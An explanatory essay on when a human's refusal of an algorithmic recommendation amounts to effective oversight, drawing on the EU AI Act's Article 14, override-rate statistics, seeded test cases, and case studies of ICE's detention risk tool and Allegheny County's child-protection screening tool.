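# When a Human Refusal of an AI Recommendation Counts as Effective Oversight

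## What a refusal can change, and how to measure it

Human oversight of AI means that people watch over a system that recommends or makes decisions, and step in when it goes wrong. Public authorities, hospitals, insurers and employers use such systems to sort benefit claims, scans, bills and job applications, and many of them offer the reassurance that a person can always refuse a recommendation. In the broad sense, a refusal is any human objection to a recommendation or to the action that follows from it. Less attention goes to what happens after the objection. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and found that researchers invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, what evidence they see or whether they may overrule the system.

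In a hypothetical case, a claimant's income support is up for renewal. A system compares the declared income with tax records and recommends ending the payment. A caseworker opens the file, suspects that the system has counted one wage twice, and objects.

A reviewer's objection to stopping a claimant's payment may have no effect, for several reasons. She may send the file back to the system, which works from the same tax records and returns the same recommendation. She may ask a colleague for a second opinion, but he sees the same screen, has the same monthly target for closed files, and confirms the recommendation. Or everyone may agree with her, but the payment stops anyway because an overnight job has already removed the claimant from the payment list.

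These failures need different repairs. A rerun can change the result only if somebody corrects the input. The colleague is a similar reviewer, someone who shares the first decision's information, incentives or typical errors. The file needs an independent review, whose errors are unrelated to the first decision because the reviewer, the evidence or the incentives differ. The lost payment is a fault in execution, the step that puts a decision into effect, so better reviewing would not have helped.

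Shared performance targets have undermined human review in practice. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against the income that welfare claimants had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes how performance targets rewarded the volume of notices over their accuracy, and how many employees processed them without a proper review. A second employee under the same target would probably have done the same. The paper recommends that for important decisions a second person check the first, either in sequence or in parallel, where neither knows the other's answer. Working in parallel keeps the first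 opinion from influencing the second, but it doesn't remove the pressure of a target that both people share.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who objects, and to what. The caseworker is a reviewer, who reads a recommendation before anyone acts on it. Her refusal is an override if she has the authority to replace the recommendation with another decision. An operator runs the machinery, here the overnight job, and can refuse to execute it without having any opinion on the file. That refusal is a stop. The claimant, as the person affected, often learns of the decision only after it has taken effect. If the caseworker overrides the recommendation but nobody stops the job, the claimant can go unpaid even though the right decision is in the file. If the operator only stops the job, payments continue until somebody restarts it with the old recommendation still in it.

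Much then depends on the default, the outcome if nobody objects. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) uses it to distinguish two human roles. A person is a "gate" if no decision can be made without their contribution, as when a computer acts only after a human approves. A person is a "switch" if the process finishes by itself and they can only prevent or alter the result, as when a computer gives a human a limited time to veto. If the caseworker is a gate, the payment continues unless she approves ending it, whereas if she is a switch, it ends unless her objection reaches the overnight job in time.

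Baum and Laux argue that a gate, where a person must approve every file, may provide no oversight at all. Someone who clicks "approve" without judgement is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce the risks substantially. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between a task layer, which holds the AI system and the people who work with it, and an oversight layer, which monitors the task layer and intervenes in it. In its hospital example, the clinicians who read head scans with an AI tool belong to the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses belongs to the oversight layer. By that scheme, a caseworker who approves files all day belongs to the task layer, and somebody else ought to oversee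 that work. The line is not always sharp, since the same framework treats a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as real-time oversight. Baum and Laux also co-wrote the larger paper, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker support than agreement between independent groups would be.

### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, requires in Article 14 that people can effectively oversee "high-risk" systems. Paragraph 4, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (d) they can decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Under point (e) they can intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure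 that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Point (d) is mainly about recommendations and point (e) about a system in motion. (Paragraph 5 adds a check by two people for remote biometric identification, with exceptions.)

Points (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can do with the system. Paragraph 4 has no rule on what a supervisor may later do with an override, so a tool with a working override button seems to satisfy point (d) even if the supervisor cancels every override. Point (e) has a similar gap, because its stop halts the AI system, but the overnight job that edits the payment list may be an ordinary program outside it. Paragraph 1 might close these gaps, since it requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, which Baum and Laux read as requiring a genuine capacity to intervene.

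None of this binds anyone yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the same dates. Older sources and some new ones still give 2 August 2026, as Chaturvedi and colleagues do.

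The benefits office falls under Annex III, which covers essential services. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a law firm's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement does not by itself remove a system from the high-risk class, so having a caseworker is not enough to exempt the office. The office may still have until 2 August 2030 to comply. For a system already in service when the duties begin, the Omnibus applies the Act only after significant changes to the system's design, but providers and public-sector users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by that date in any case.

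### Three views of what counts

Suppose the caseworker's tool meets every requirement of Article 14 and the payment still ends. People who agree on the facts in the file can disagree about whether her refusal was effective oversight because they have different views of what refusals are for.

Some would say that the authority to refuse is enough for effective oversight, because the law can give the caseworker this power but cannot make her use it well or make her supervisor agree with her. On this view, a supervisor who corrects junior staff is doing an ordinary part of the job. Baum and Laux probably give the best argument for this position, although their own standard is stricter. An overseer who watches attentively and lets a sound recommendation pass has not changed that decision, but she would have prevented a defective one, and they hold that much of effective oversight consists in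 this. An office with very few refusals could therefore have excellent oversight.

The argument only works if she would have prevented the defective decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to override the category. But the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up. A jobseeker in the wrong category could not rely on an adviser to correct it. The same paper takes four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the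 role. Formal authority provides the means to intervene and perhaps some of the agency.

A more demanding view requires oversight to improve the outcome. The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, and "effective" oversight as involvement with "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes", specifically by preventing or mitigating harm, promoting fairness and making decisions better and more accountable. The EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation, so these definitions don't indicate how a court will read Article 14. Gaube and colleagues also judge effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This view is attractive because the claimant needs the right payment, and a caseworker who refuses sound recommendations does damage, however much authority she has. The EDPS cites experiments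 on hiring and lending decisions that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one without that design. Employees also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, so it would be odd to count their refusals as a safeguard merely because they were free to refuse.

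This view is hard to apply to a single case. Harm shows up in totals across cases, often months later, and for many decisions nobody ever learns the right answer. Baum and Laux concede that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". If the caseworker objects for good reasons and a tribunal sides with the system a year later, it seems wrong to conclude that her objection was not oversight.

Data protection guidance suggests an intermediate standard, under which a refusal counts if it leads to a fresh and open reconsideration, even if the result stays the same. The guidance arose from the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the European Data Protection Board expect reviewers to actively check the recommendation, consider all the available input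 data, and weigh up and interpret what the system proposes. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) likewise advises that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the recommendation. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes two recruitment decisions that both involve a human, though only the first involves any thought. A hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected with a manager's click because of a low score.

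An advantage of this view is that it leaves room for discretion. Two careful people can differ over whether a claimant's hardship is serious enough to justify an exception, and the claimant can fairly ask for a decision-maker who might have decided differently. Its weakness is that records don't show whether the decision-maker had an open mind. A supervisor can write "reconsidered, no change" after an afternoon's review or without opening the file.

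Authority to refuse a recommendation seems to be little more than a precondition for effective oversight. Outcomes are the right measure for an office as a whole, but openness is a more reasonable requirement for a single file, provided that somebody can check for it.

### Two rates

The override rate, the share of recommendations that people refuse, whatever happens afterwards, is the easiest figure to collect. In an invented example, the benefits office receives 1,000 recommendations in a month and its caseworkers refuse 80 of them.

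| What happened after the refusal | Files | Share of the 80 refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A supervisor reversed the refusal and restored the recommendation | 30 | 37.5% |
| The payment ended before the refusal arrived | 20 | 25% |
| The decision changed | 30 | 37.5% |

The override rate is 80 / 1,000, or 8%. The share of refusals that take effect, meaning the action taken differs from the one recommended, is 30 / 80, or 37.5%. Multiplying the two gives the share of all recommendations for which a refusal changed the action, which is 0.08 × 0.375 = 0.03, or 3%. If an office publishes only the 8%, readers may believe that humans corrected more than twice as many recommendations as they did.

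The 20 late refusals belong among the refusals that did not take effect, with a separate column for later repairs. Some of those claimants will get their money back after a few weeks, but the action taken was still the one the system recommended, and their rent fell due in the meantime. In those files the caseworker was at best a slow switch, whatever the office's manual says about her role. If she had been a true gate, no payment would have ended without her approval.

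An office can easily raise the share of refusals that take effect without protecting any more claimants. Suppose the supervisor makes it clear that she dislikes refusals, and caseworkers stop raising any file they expect to lose. If they now refuse only the 30 recommendations where they would have succeeded anyway, the share jumps from 37.5% to 100%. The override rate falls to 3%, and the same 30 claimants keep their money. The Polish managers who discouraged overrides could have produced a high share in this way. An office should therefore publish both rates, because neither means much without the other.

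The two rates together don't show whether the supervisor was right to reverse those 30 refusals. In the case of the wage that the system seemed to have counted twice, the supervisor might telephone the employer and learn that the claimant holds two jobs there at identical pay. The recommendation would then stand and the payment would end, but the refusal would still have served its purpose, because the payment would have continued if the employer had confirmed only one job. A supervisor in another office might restore the same recommendation without opening the file. Both offices would record "refusal reversed". If all 30 reversals followed checks like the telephone call, the low share means that caseworkers often object to sound recommendations. That may call for training, or it may just be a consequence of having people who speak up.

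### Testing a review with seeded cases

Both rates leave out errors that nobody refuses. People may miss these errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 and summarised by the EDPS, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions for the standard diagnostic category. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. Explanations do not reliably prevent this. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for invented patients, and wrong recommendations led to worse choices when they came with a limited but easily readable explanation. Article 14(4)(b) requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, which is a modest requirement given that even experienced radiologists were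 affected. The EDPS suggests that, where time allows, people record their own judgement before they see the system's.

Automation bias makes a low override rate hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure could come from officers who carefully check a system that is right 95% of the time, or from officers who rarely check a much less accurate one.

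The experimenters could tell the difference because they knew the right answers in advance. An office can do the same with seeded cases, which are files with a known error mixed in among the real ones. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS recommends as a model. The system inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught or missed them. Airports use it mainly to keep screeners alert, but the same method can also test the whole review path, meaning the people, evidence, rules and incentives that a case passes through after a refusal.

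For the benefits office, somebody might write 40 fictional files, each with a recommendation to end the payment and a caseworker's objection. In 20 of them, the recommendation contains a real error, such as a wage counted twice, and the objection is right. In the other 20, the recommendation is sound and the objection is mistaken. All 40 are mixed into the supervisor's ordinary work. Suppose one supervisor restores the recommendation in 3 of the 20 flawed files and 18 of the 20 sound ones. Her decision depends heavily on whether the recommendation contains an error. Another supervisor restores it in 17 of the flawed files and 18 of the sound ones. She also accepts some objections, but an error in the recommendation has almost no effect on her decision. Both supervisors might still report the same number of reversals in a month of real files.

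Twenty flawed files is a small sample, but it is enough to expose a review that hardly ever works. A supervisor who corrected 14% of such errors would correct none of the 20 slightly less than 5% of the time (0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.049). Correcting none is therefore good evidence that her true rate is below 14%.

The office can also seed cases at other points of the path to test other steps. Placing a flawed recommendation in the caseworker's queue with no objection attached shows whether she notices the error. Adding a fictional claimant to the payment list shows whether an accepted refusal arrives before the overnight job runs. With the second supervisor in charge, training the caseworkers to spot more errors would change few decisions, and seeded cases would show this before the office paid for the course.

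A good score on seeded files may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because people who write these files tend to plant the errors they can think of, while flawed algorithms often go wrong in subtle ways. Staff who learn to recognise the fictional files will also treat them with special care. When a decision depends on discretion, there may be no known error to plant. The closest substitute is a pair of files that match except for one fact, such as an eviction notice, that the office has agreed beforehand should decide the case. If the reviewer gives both files the same answer, the notice did not affect the decision.

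## Immigration detention: officers' release decisions reversed by supervisors

When US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests someone over an immigration violation, it has 48 hours to decide whether to detain them during their deportation case. A program called the Risk Classification Assessment makes a recommendation, an officer agrees or disagrees with it, and a supervisor makes the final decision. An officer who disagrees with a recommendation to detain someone can therefore release them only if the supervisor agrees.

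Researchers can study these refusals in unusual detail because some sued for the records. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) describes more than six years of requests and litigation. ICE's parent department, Homeland Security, at first claimed to have no documents on how the algorithm worked, but eventually handed over the scoring rules, training materials and summary results for 1.4 million assessments.

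### From the arrest to the supervisor's decision

Koulish and Evans (2020) describe the assessment's four parts in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*. An officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or sole responsibility for a dependant. The software then checks whether the law makes detention mandatory, for instance because of certain convictions or an existing removal order. If so, it recommends detention without bond, whatever the person's risk.

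The other two parts score public safety and flight risk. The public safety score depends on the number, severity and recency of a person's offenses, which the software mostly draws from an FBI database. The flight risk score originally depended on ties to the country, such as family, a stable address, a work permit or a lawyer, and the officer collected most of this information in an interview. The software converts each score to a low, medium or high level, and the two levels together determine the recommendation.

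The original design had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on a bond of a stated amount, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. The officer must give reasons for any disagreement. The supervisor reads the recommendation and the officer's comments, then decides.

A detained person may be able to challenge the result before an immigration judge, though this can take weeks or months. The judge's review is the closest thing here to an independent one, because immigration judges work outside ICE and, according to Evans and Koulish, never see the tool's recommendation. Evans and Koulish object to this secrecy because ICE's lawyers never have to defend the scoring in court. One advantage of the secrecy is that judges can't defer to a recommendation they haven't seen.

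The software does not change what the law allows. Where detention is not mandatory, section 236(a) of the Immigration and Nationality Act lets ICE detain the person, set a bond of at least $1,500, or grant conditional parole, and the regulations require a case-by-case decision. An officer could still propose release, and a supervisor could order it, even if the tool had no release option.

### The change of 5 June 2017

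On 5 June 2017 ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. The same update cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than 90% of cases. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) examines what officers and supervisors did next.

Hausman used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before and after a date to see whether the outcome jumps by more than the existing trend would predict. People arrested in early June were probably much like people arrested in late May, so a sudden jump would suggest that the software change was responsible. The chance of release, including release on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%, so roughly 50 more people in every 1,000 assessed stayed in custody than would have under the old version.

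Officers refused only a slightly larger share of detention recommendations under the new version. If they had been forming their own view of each case, they would have refused many more. Before the change, they had overridden well over half of release recommendations and almost no detention recommendations, whereas judges in criminal bail cases override in both directions. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release, so a smaller share of refusals took effect. Releases halved, but anyone tracking only the override rate for detention recommendations would have seen slightly more human intervention.

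The design largely rules out slow changes as the cause of the drop in releases. President Trump had ordered an end to "catch and release" in January 2017, and the homeland security secretary told officers in February to treat all immigration violations alike, but these orders alone should not produce a sudden change on one day in June. However, ICE changed the flight risk scores at the same time as the recommendations, and Hausman could not measure how much each contributed to the drop. His data also lacked demographic information, so he could not test whether the change affected some nationalities or races more than others. Neither limitation undermines the finding that the update as a whole reduced releases.

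#### What supervisors did with a free choice

Records from New York complicate the idea that staff simply followed the screen. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued ICE for them in December 2018, and Hausman, who had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until the previous summer, analysed them for a later case in the *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020). These are his figures for people whom the tool rated low on both public safety and flight risk:

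| Year | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | Tool left it to a supervisor | Detained without bond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 1 | 116 (35%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 0 | 66 (58%) |
| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 72 | 208 (85%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 144 | 158 (97%) |

In 2018 the tool referred 144 of these 163 people to a supervisor without making a recommendation. Only five of the 163 were released, so supervisors detained at least 139 of the 144. Automation bias can't explain these decisions, because there was no recommendation to defer to.

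The 2017 row suggests that staff began rejecting release recommendations more often before the tool stopped making them. The tool recommended release for 148 people that year, all by 5 June. Over the whole year, only 36 people in this group were released or offered bond, so ICE must have detained at least 112 people without bond despite a recommendation to release them. Koulish and Evans, who used an overlapping set of New York records, found the same shift in a wider group. For people the tool rated a low risk to public safety, the override rate rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then fell quickly once the tool stopped recommending release.

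Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers' overrides drove the change to the algorithm, but the January order may have caused both. ABA Journal reports that ICE cited the order when it explained why the release option was removed. The New York pattern is also consistent with Hausman's national result. Some staff were already refusing to release low-risk people in the spring of 2017, and the new version probably led other staff to detain people whom they would otherwise have released on the algorithm's recommendation.

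Something similar had happened to bond under President Obama. The tool last recommended bond in New York on 13 February 2015. ICE's New York office almost stopped setting bond after that, although the law still allowed it. The office had set bond in 1,112 cases in 2013 and 559 in 2014, but did so in only 45 cases in 2015 and one in 2016. An ICE spokesperson later told reporters that the tool could still recommend bond, but Hausman counted no such recommendation in the 11,185 New York cases after that February. Managers may also have told supervisors to stop setting bond, in which case the software only helped to carry out an instruction.

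The supervisor is a similar reviewer in the sense used earlier. He works for the same agency as the officer and reads the same assessment. Like the officer, he would be blamed if a released person committed a serious crime, while a needless detention would probably attract little notice. ICE officers are almost never willing to override towards release, which Hausman suggests may be because they answer to these supervisors and so lack independence. Sending more refusals to supervisors in the same hierarchy is unlikely to help.

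### Reasons for releases, none for detentions

The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general audited the tool in June 2024. According to HSToday (2024), the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3%. In a statistical sample of 266 files from those releases, the inspector general found 190, or 71%, in which officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified the decision.

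The 3% includes only people who were released, so it is not the officers' override rate, which would also include the release decisions that supervisors reversed. It corresponds to the 3% in the benefits office example, the share of all recommendations for which a refusal changed the action. The number of releases officers proposed in those two years is not known.

The tool had classified 328 of the 11,754 people as a high risk to public safety and 11,608 as a high flight risk. The flight risk figure needs careful reading because Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, found that most high ratings followed automatically from being in expedited removal, a fast-track deportation procedure. Asylum seekers with family in the country also received them. The study's data end in 2019, so the proportion of automatic ratings may have changed since.

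A poorly documented release may still have been the right decision, but the 71% figure means that a later reader could not tell, which is itself a problem. The inspector general, quoted in The Blaze's *ICE released over 11000 high flight risk illegal aliens*, argues that ICE cannot ensure transparency if staff don't record why they deviated. That is correct, but the same argument applies to the detentions, and ICE's tool prompts for an explanation only when someone disagrees with it.

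Such a rule makes refusing a recommendation slower than accepting it. Suppose an officer thinks that 20 of the 100 detention recommendations on her desk are wrong, and each refusal takes her 15 minutes to justify properly. Refusing all 20 would take five hours, and she knows that her supervisor may reverse them anyway. Accepting them takes no extra time. She will probably refuse only the few she feels most strongly about, and it will then appear from the records that she agreed with the rest.

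The rule also distorts audit findings. Releases come with written reasons, so an auditor who samples them will find weak ones. Detentions that followed the recommendation might have no explanation at all, and the auditor could not count this as a fault if the procedure never required one. Scrutiny then falls mainly on releases, and an officer who reads the audit will learn that releasing people gets staff into trouble.

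There is still a good case for requiring reasons. A supervisor can check a written reason, just as the supervisor in the benefits office could call the employer about the wage. Without one, she can only compare the officer's conclusion with the tool's. Requiring reasons also discourages careless or prejudiced decisions. Hausman cites Mummolo's study of street stops in New York after the police department began to require more documentation for each stop. Officers made fewer stops, and a larger share of their searches turned up contraband, so the requirement seems to have deterred mainly stops with weaker grounds.

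Unlike the New York police, who had to justify an intrusion, ICE staff have to justify releasing someone. If requiring paperwork for a decision deters the weaker cases, ICE's rule will reduce releases without reducing poorly justified detentions. If ICE also required reasons for detaining people whom the tool rates as low risk, it could deter the poorly justified ones. This would fit the regulations, which call for an individual decision for everyone whose detention is not mandatory.

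Writing reasons in every case would not take much staff time. Ten minutes for each of the 339,478 detention recommendations comes to about 57,000 hours over two years. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is roughly 16 full-time staff in a division with more than 8,600 employees. The more serious objection is that staff would paste in the same sentence every time. A supervisor could reduce this by asking for full reasons in a random sample of accepted recommendations and reading them as critically as the reasons for refusals.

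None of this would help people who were never assessed with the tool. The inspector general found that ICE skipped the assessment for 43% of the people it detained in 2022 and 33% in 2023. New York and Newark completed every assessment, while Houston completed about 31%, and officers there claimed that each office could "do things their way". The office in charge of the process had closed in January 2017, and ICE never reassigned its duties, so nobody was clearly responsible for the tool when it lost the release option five months later. ICE agreed to name a responsible office and write formal guidance on justifications, with a target date of 29 November 2024.

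### Scoring rules that followed the overrides

Refusals can also change later recommendations if the people who maintain a system treat them as evidence of its mistakes. ICE did this from early on. According to the New York study by Koulish and Evans, the agency judged the tool by how often staff overrode it, which gave the designers an incentive to produce recommendations that supervisors already agreed with.

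Staff objected more often when the tool rated a case a low security risk than when it rated one high. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm, and counted "dissents", meaning written objections by officers and supervisors. Under version 2.3, in use around the 2012 election, staff dissented in 32.6% of low-risk cases and 17.8% of high-risk ones. Under version 6.3, in use before the 2016 election, the rates were 20.3% and 1.7%. (One figure caption in the paper gives different gaps, apparently because two of these numbers are swapped.)

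Low-risk and high-risk cases may differ in other ways, so Koulish and Calvo split the gap into two parts with a standard technique called an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Write y for the dissent rate, x for measured features such as the flight risk rating and the office's caseload, and ρ for how strongly staff dissent in response to those features, with L for low-risk cases and H for high-risk ones. Then:

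y_L − y_H = (x_L − x_H)ρ_H + (ρ_L − ρ_H)x_L

The term with x_L − x_H is the part of the gap that comes from differences in the cases. The term with ρ_L − ρ_H is the part that comes from staff reacting differently to the same features. Koulish and Calvo call this second part punitive bias. It accounted for 4.7 of the 14.9 percentage points in version 2.3 and 9.9 of the 18.6 points in version 6.3.

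The calculation does not establish bias. Staff read the whole file and may notice a danger that the model leaves out. A tool that rated too many dangerous people as low risk would also produce a large remainder.

The timing of the dissents is better evidence. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union announced its support for Donald Trump. Staff dissented in an average of 26% of low-risk cases in the 44 days around the announcement, but the rate was 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after. A sudden change in how dangerous the detainees were is very unlikely to explain this increase. A regression over the whole period estimates a smaller effect of the announcement, about 4.6 percentage points in the gap between low-risk and high-risk dissent, so the two-day spike exaggerates the lasting effect. Over the run-up to the election, the overall dissent rate rose from about 4% to almost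 14%, although the algorithm did not change.

Many early overrides reflected office policy more than the individual case. Evans and Koulish found that the training materials told supervisors to override a recommendation when it conflicted with their office's existing policy on detention and bond. Such an override does not show whether the tool misjudged the person's risk.

In January 2014, ICE headquarters told field offices that it was changing the tool's scoring to better match ICE's priorities and the decisions staff were actually making. The stated aim was for supervisors to need to override less often. The new rules gave more weight to criminal records, so fewer people received a low security score. Dissent declined over the successive versions, but the new scoring cannot explain the whole decline. Koulish and Calvo show that the officers' dissent rate had already fallen from 30% to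 a little over 15% in the year after the 2012 election, while the algorithm stayed the same.

A further revision in February 2015 replaced most of the family and community factors in the flight score with enforcement priorities, chiefly whether the person had entered the country after 1 January 2014. Drug possession moved up from low severity and now produced a medium public safety rating. But the revision was more lenient on minor traffic offenses, creating a "lowest" severity class for them that took driving without a licence out of the public safety score. The revision followed President Obama's new enforcement priorities, so the overrides cannot be its only cause. The overrides' link to the January 2014 revision is much clearer, because headquarters stated that revision's purpose.

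If supervisors reject one recommendation in five, the tool may well be badly designed, and their objections are an obvious place to look for the faults. But ICE treated agreement as the goal, which was a mistake because a designer can always lower the override rate by copying what reviewers already do, including their prejudices and local habits. The lower rate then looks like an improvement. To find out whether the low ratings were too generous, a designer would check how many people rated low-risk missed their hearings or committed offenses after release. Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice and weighting of the risk factors, but received no documents that showed where the risk logic came from.

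Even good outcome data would reveal mistaken releases much more easily than mistaken detentions, because ICE can see when a released person absconds but cannot observe whether a detained person would have come to court. As ICE detains more people, it therefore learns less about whom it could safely release.

### The tool and detention policy since 2025

ICE still keeps the tool's ratings. In November 2025 a federal court in Chicago ordered the government to specify which of 614 people would pose a high public safety risk if released. The list attached to the Department of Justice's *Defendants' Notice of Certificate of Compliance* (2025) has columns for each person's public safety risk, flight risk and "RCA Final Decision". ICE designated 16 of the 614 as high public safety risks. The tool had rated only one of the 16 as a high public safety risk and four as low, and ICE did not designate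 some others whom the tool had rated high. ICE may have had newer or better information about the 16, but it evidently did not base its designations on the tool's ratings alone.

For many people, the rating now has little effect on whether they are released. On 8 July 2025 ICE issued interim guidance on "applicants for admission", a category that includes people who are in the country without having been admitted. Under the guidance, they stay in custody throughout their removal proceedings unless the department grants parole, and they can no longer ask an immigration judge for a bond hearing. Customs and Border Protection issued its own guidance two days later, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants* (2025). The law firm MyAttorneyUSA explains that many of those affected could previously have sought bond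 under section 236(a), including people with long residence, family ties and no criminal history. Court challenges mean the rule for a particular detainee may depend on later rulings.

An officer who disagrees with the detention of a low-risk person in this category can now propose almost nothing else. The loss of the bond hearing probably matters more than this limit on officers. Supervisors had rarely ordered release since 2017, so the hearing was the main chance of a decision by someone outside the agency. More people also need such a hearing now. Detention Watch Network's *New ICE policy puts millions at risk of indefinite detention*, a statement from a group that campaigns against detention, put the number in ICE custody in 2025 at more than 57,000, the highest ever.

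The government has also undone some earlier release decisions. The ACLU of Northern California has brought a class action over people whom the government had released after concluding that they were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. It says ICE abruptly changed its policy in May 2025 and began arresting such people at their court hearings and check-in appointments. Released people have to attend these appointments to show that they are not flight risks.

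## Child protection and bail: overrides that changed the decision

ICE released about 3% of the people its tool recommended for detention. The child protection office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, went against its own tool far more often. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires an investigation whenever a report alleges abuse. For most other reports, such as those of neglect or a parent's drug use, staff choose whether to send an investigator ("screening in") or close the report without one ("screening out"). An override can do harm in either direction, because a needless investigation can frighten a family and may be the first step towards losing a child, while a missed one can leave a child in danger.

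Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given child protection staff a risk score for the reports they receive. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes the screening process. A call screener spends about half an hour on each report, talking to the caller and looking up the household in the county's records. She then runs the tool, which uses those records, including past reports, criminal justice history and use of public services, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. She makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score.

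### Defaults at both ends of the scale

The tool's first version combined two predictions. One was the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other was the chance that a court would remove the child from home within two years if they screened it in. Staff saw only the highest score for any child in the household. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the default was to investigate. The county called this a "mandatory screen-in", but a supervisor could still close the report after documenting the reasons.

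The Allegheny County Department of Human Services described the later rules in an April 2024 research review. If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the default is to investigate. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older, the default is not to investigate. In both cases, staff see a notice instead of the score, and supervisors may override the default. For cases between these two groups, staff see the score but no recommendation.

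The lower default was added only in November 2018, with the tool's second version, and at first covered about 4% of reports. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, add that refusing the upper default requires a supervisor's explicit approval, but refusing the lower one does not. Staff therefore have to do extra work if they want not to investigate a high-scoring family, much as ICE's staff had to justify releases.

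Staff concurred with the upper default for 61% of the reports that triggered it between 1 December 2016 and 29 November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). The other 39% ended differently from the recommendation. Like ICE's 3%, the 39% leaves out objections that a supervisor reversed.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found a much lower rate when counting children instead of reports. Supervisors screened out 21.0% of the children who fell under the default. Counting children lowers the rate if staff are more willing to investigate larger families, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Investigated reports would need to involve, on average, about 2.4 times as many children as closed ones,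 and averages in Rittenhouse and colleagues imply a ratio of only about 1.1 across all discretionary reports. The two counts also cover slightly different periods and may exclude different families. Staff clearly refused the default often, but the exact rate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

These figures are also history. They describe the first version of the tool, as does most of the research on how staff used it.

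### Wrong scores as an accidental test

An override rate of 39% doesn't show whether staff refused the right recommendations. A programming fault let researchers check this by accidentally creating seeded cases. The tool's database queries sometimes returned zero when the true figure was higher, so a family with several earlier reports could appear to have none. Scores calculated from these wrong inputs were usually too low. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could find the correct records elsewhere in the county's system.

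After the county found and disclosed the problem, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores correct inputs would have produced. The tool had shown a score for 92.5% of reports during the study period. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The most informative reports were those where the error moved a child's score across the threshold of 18, because the default was then also wrong.

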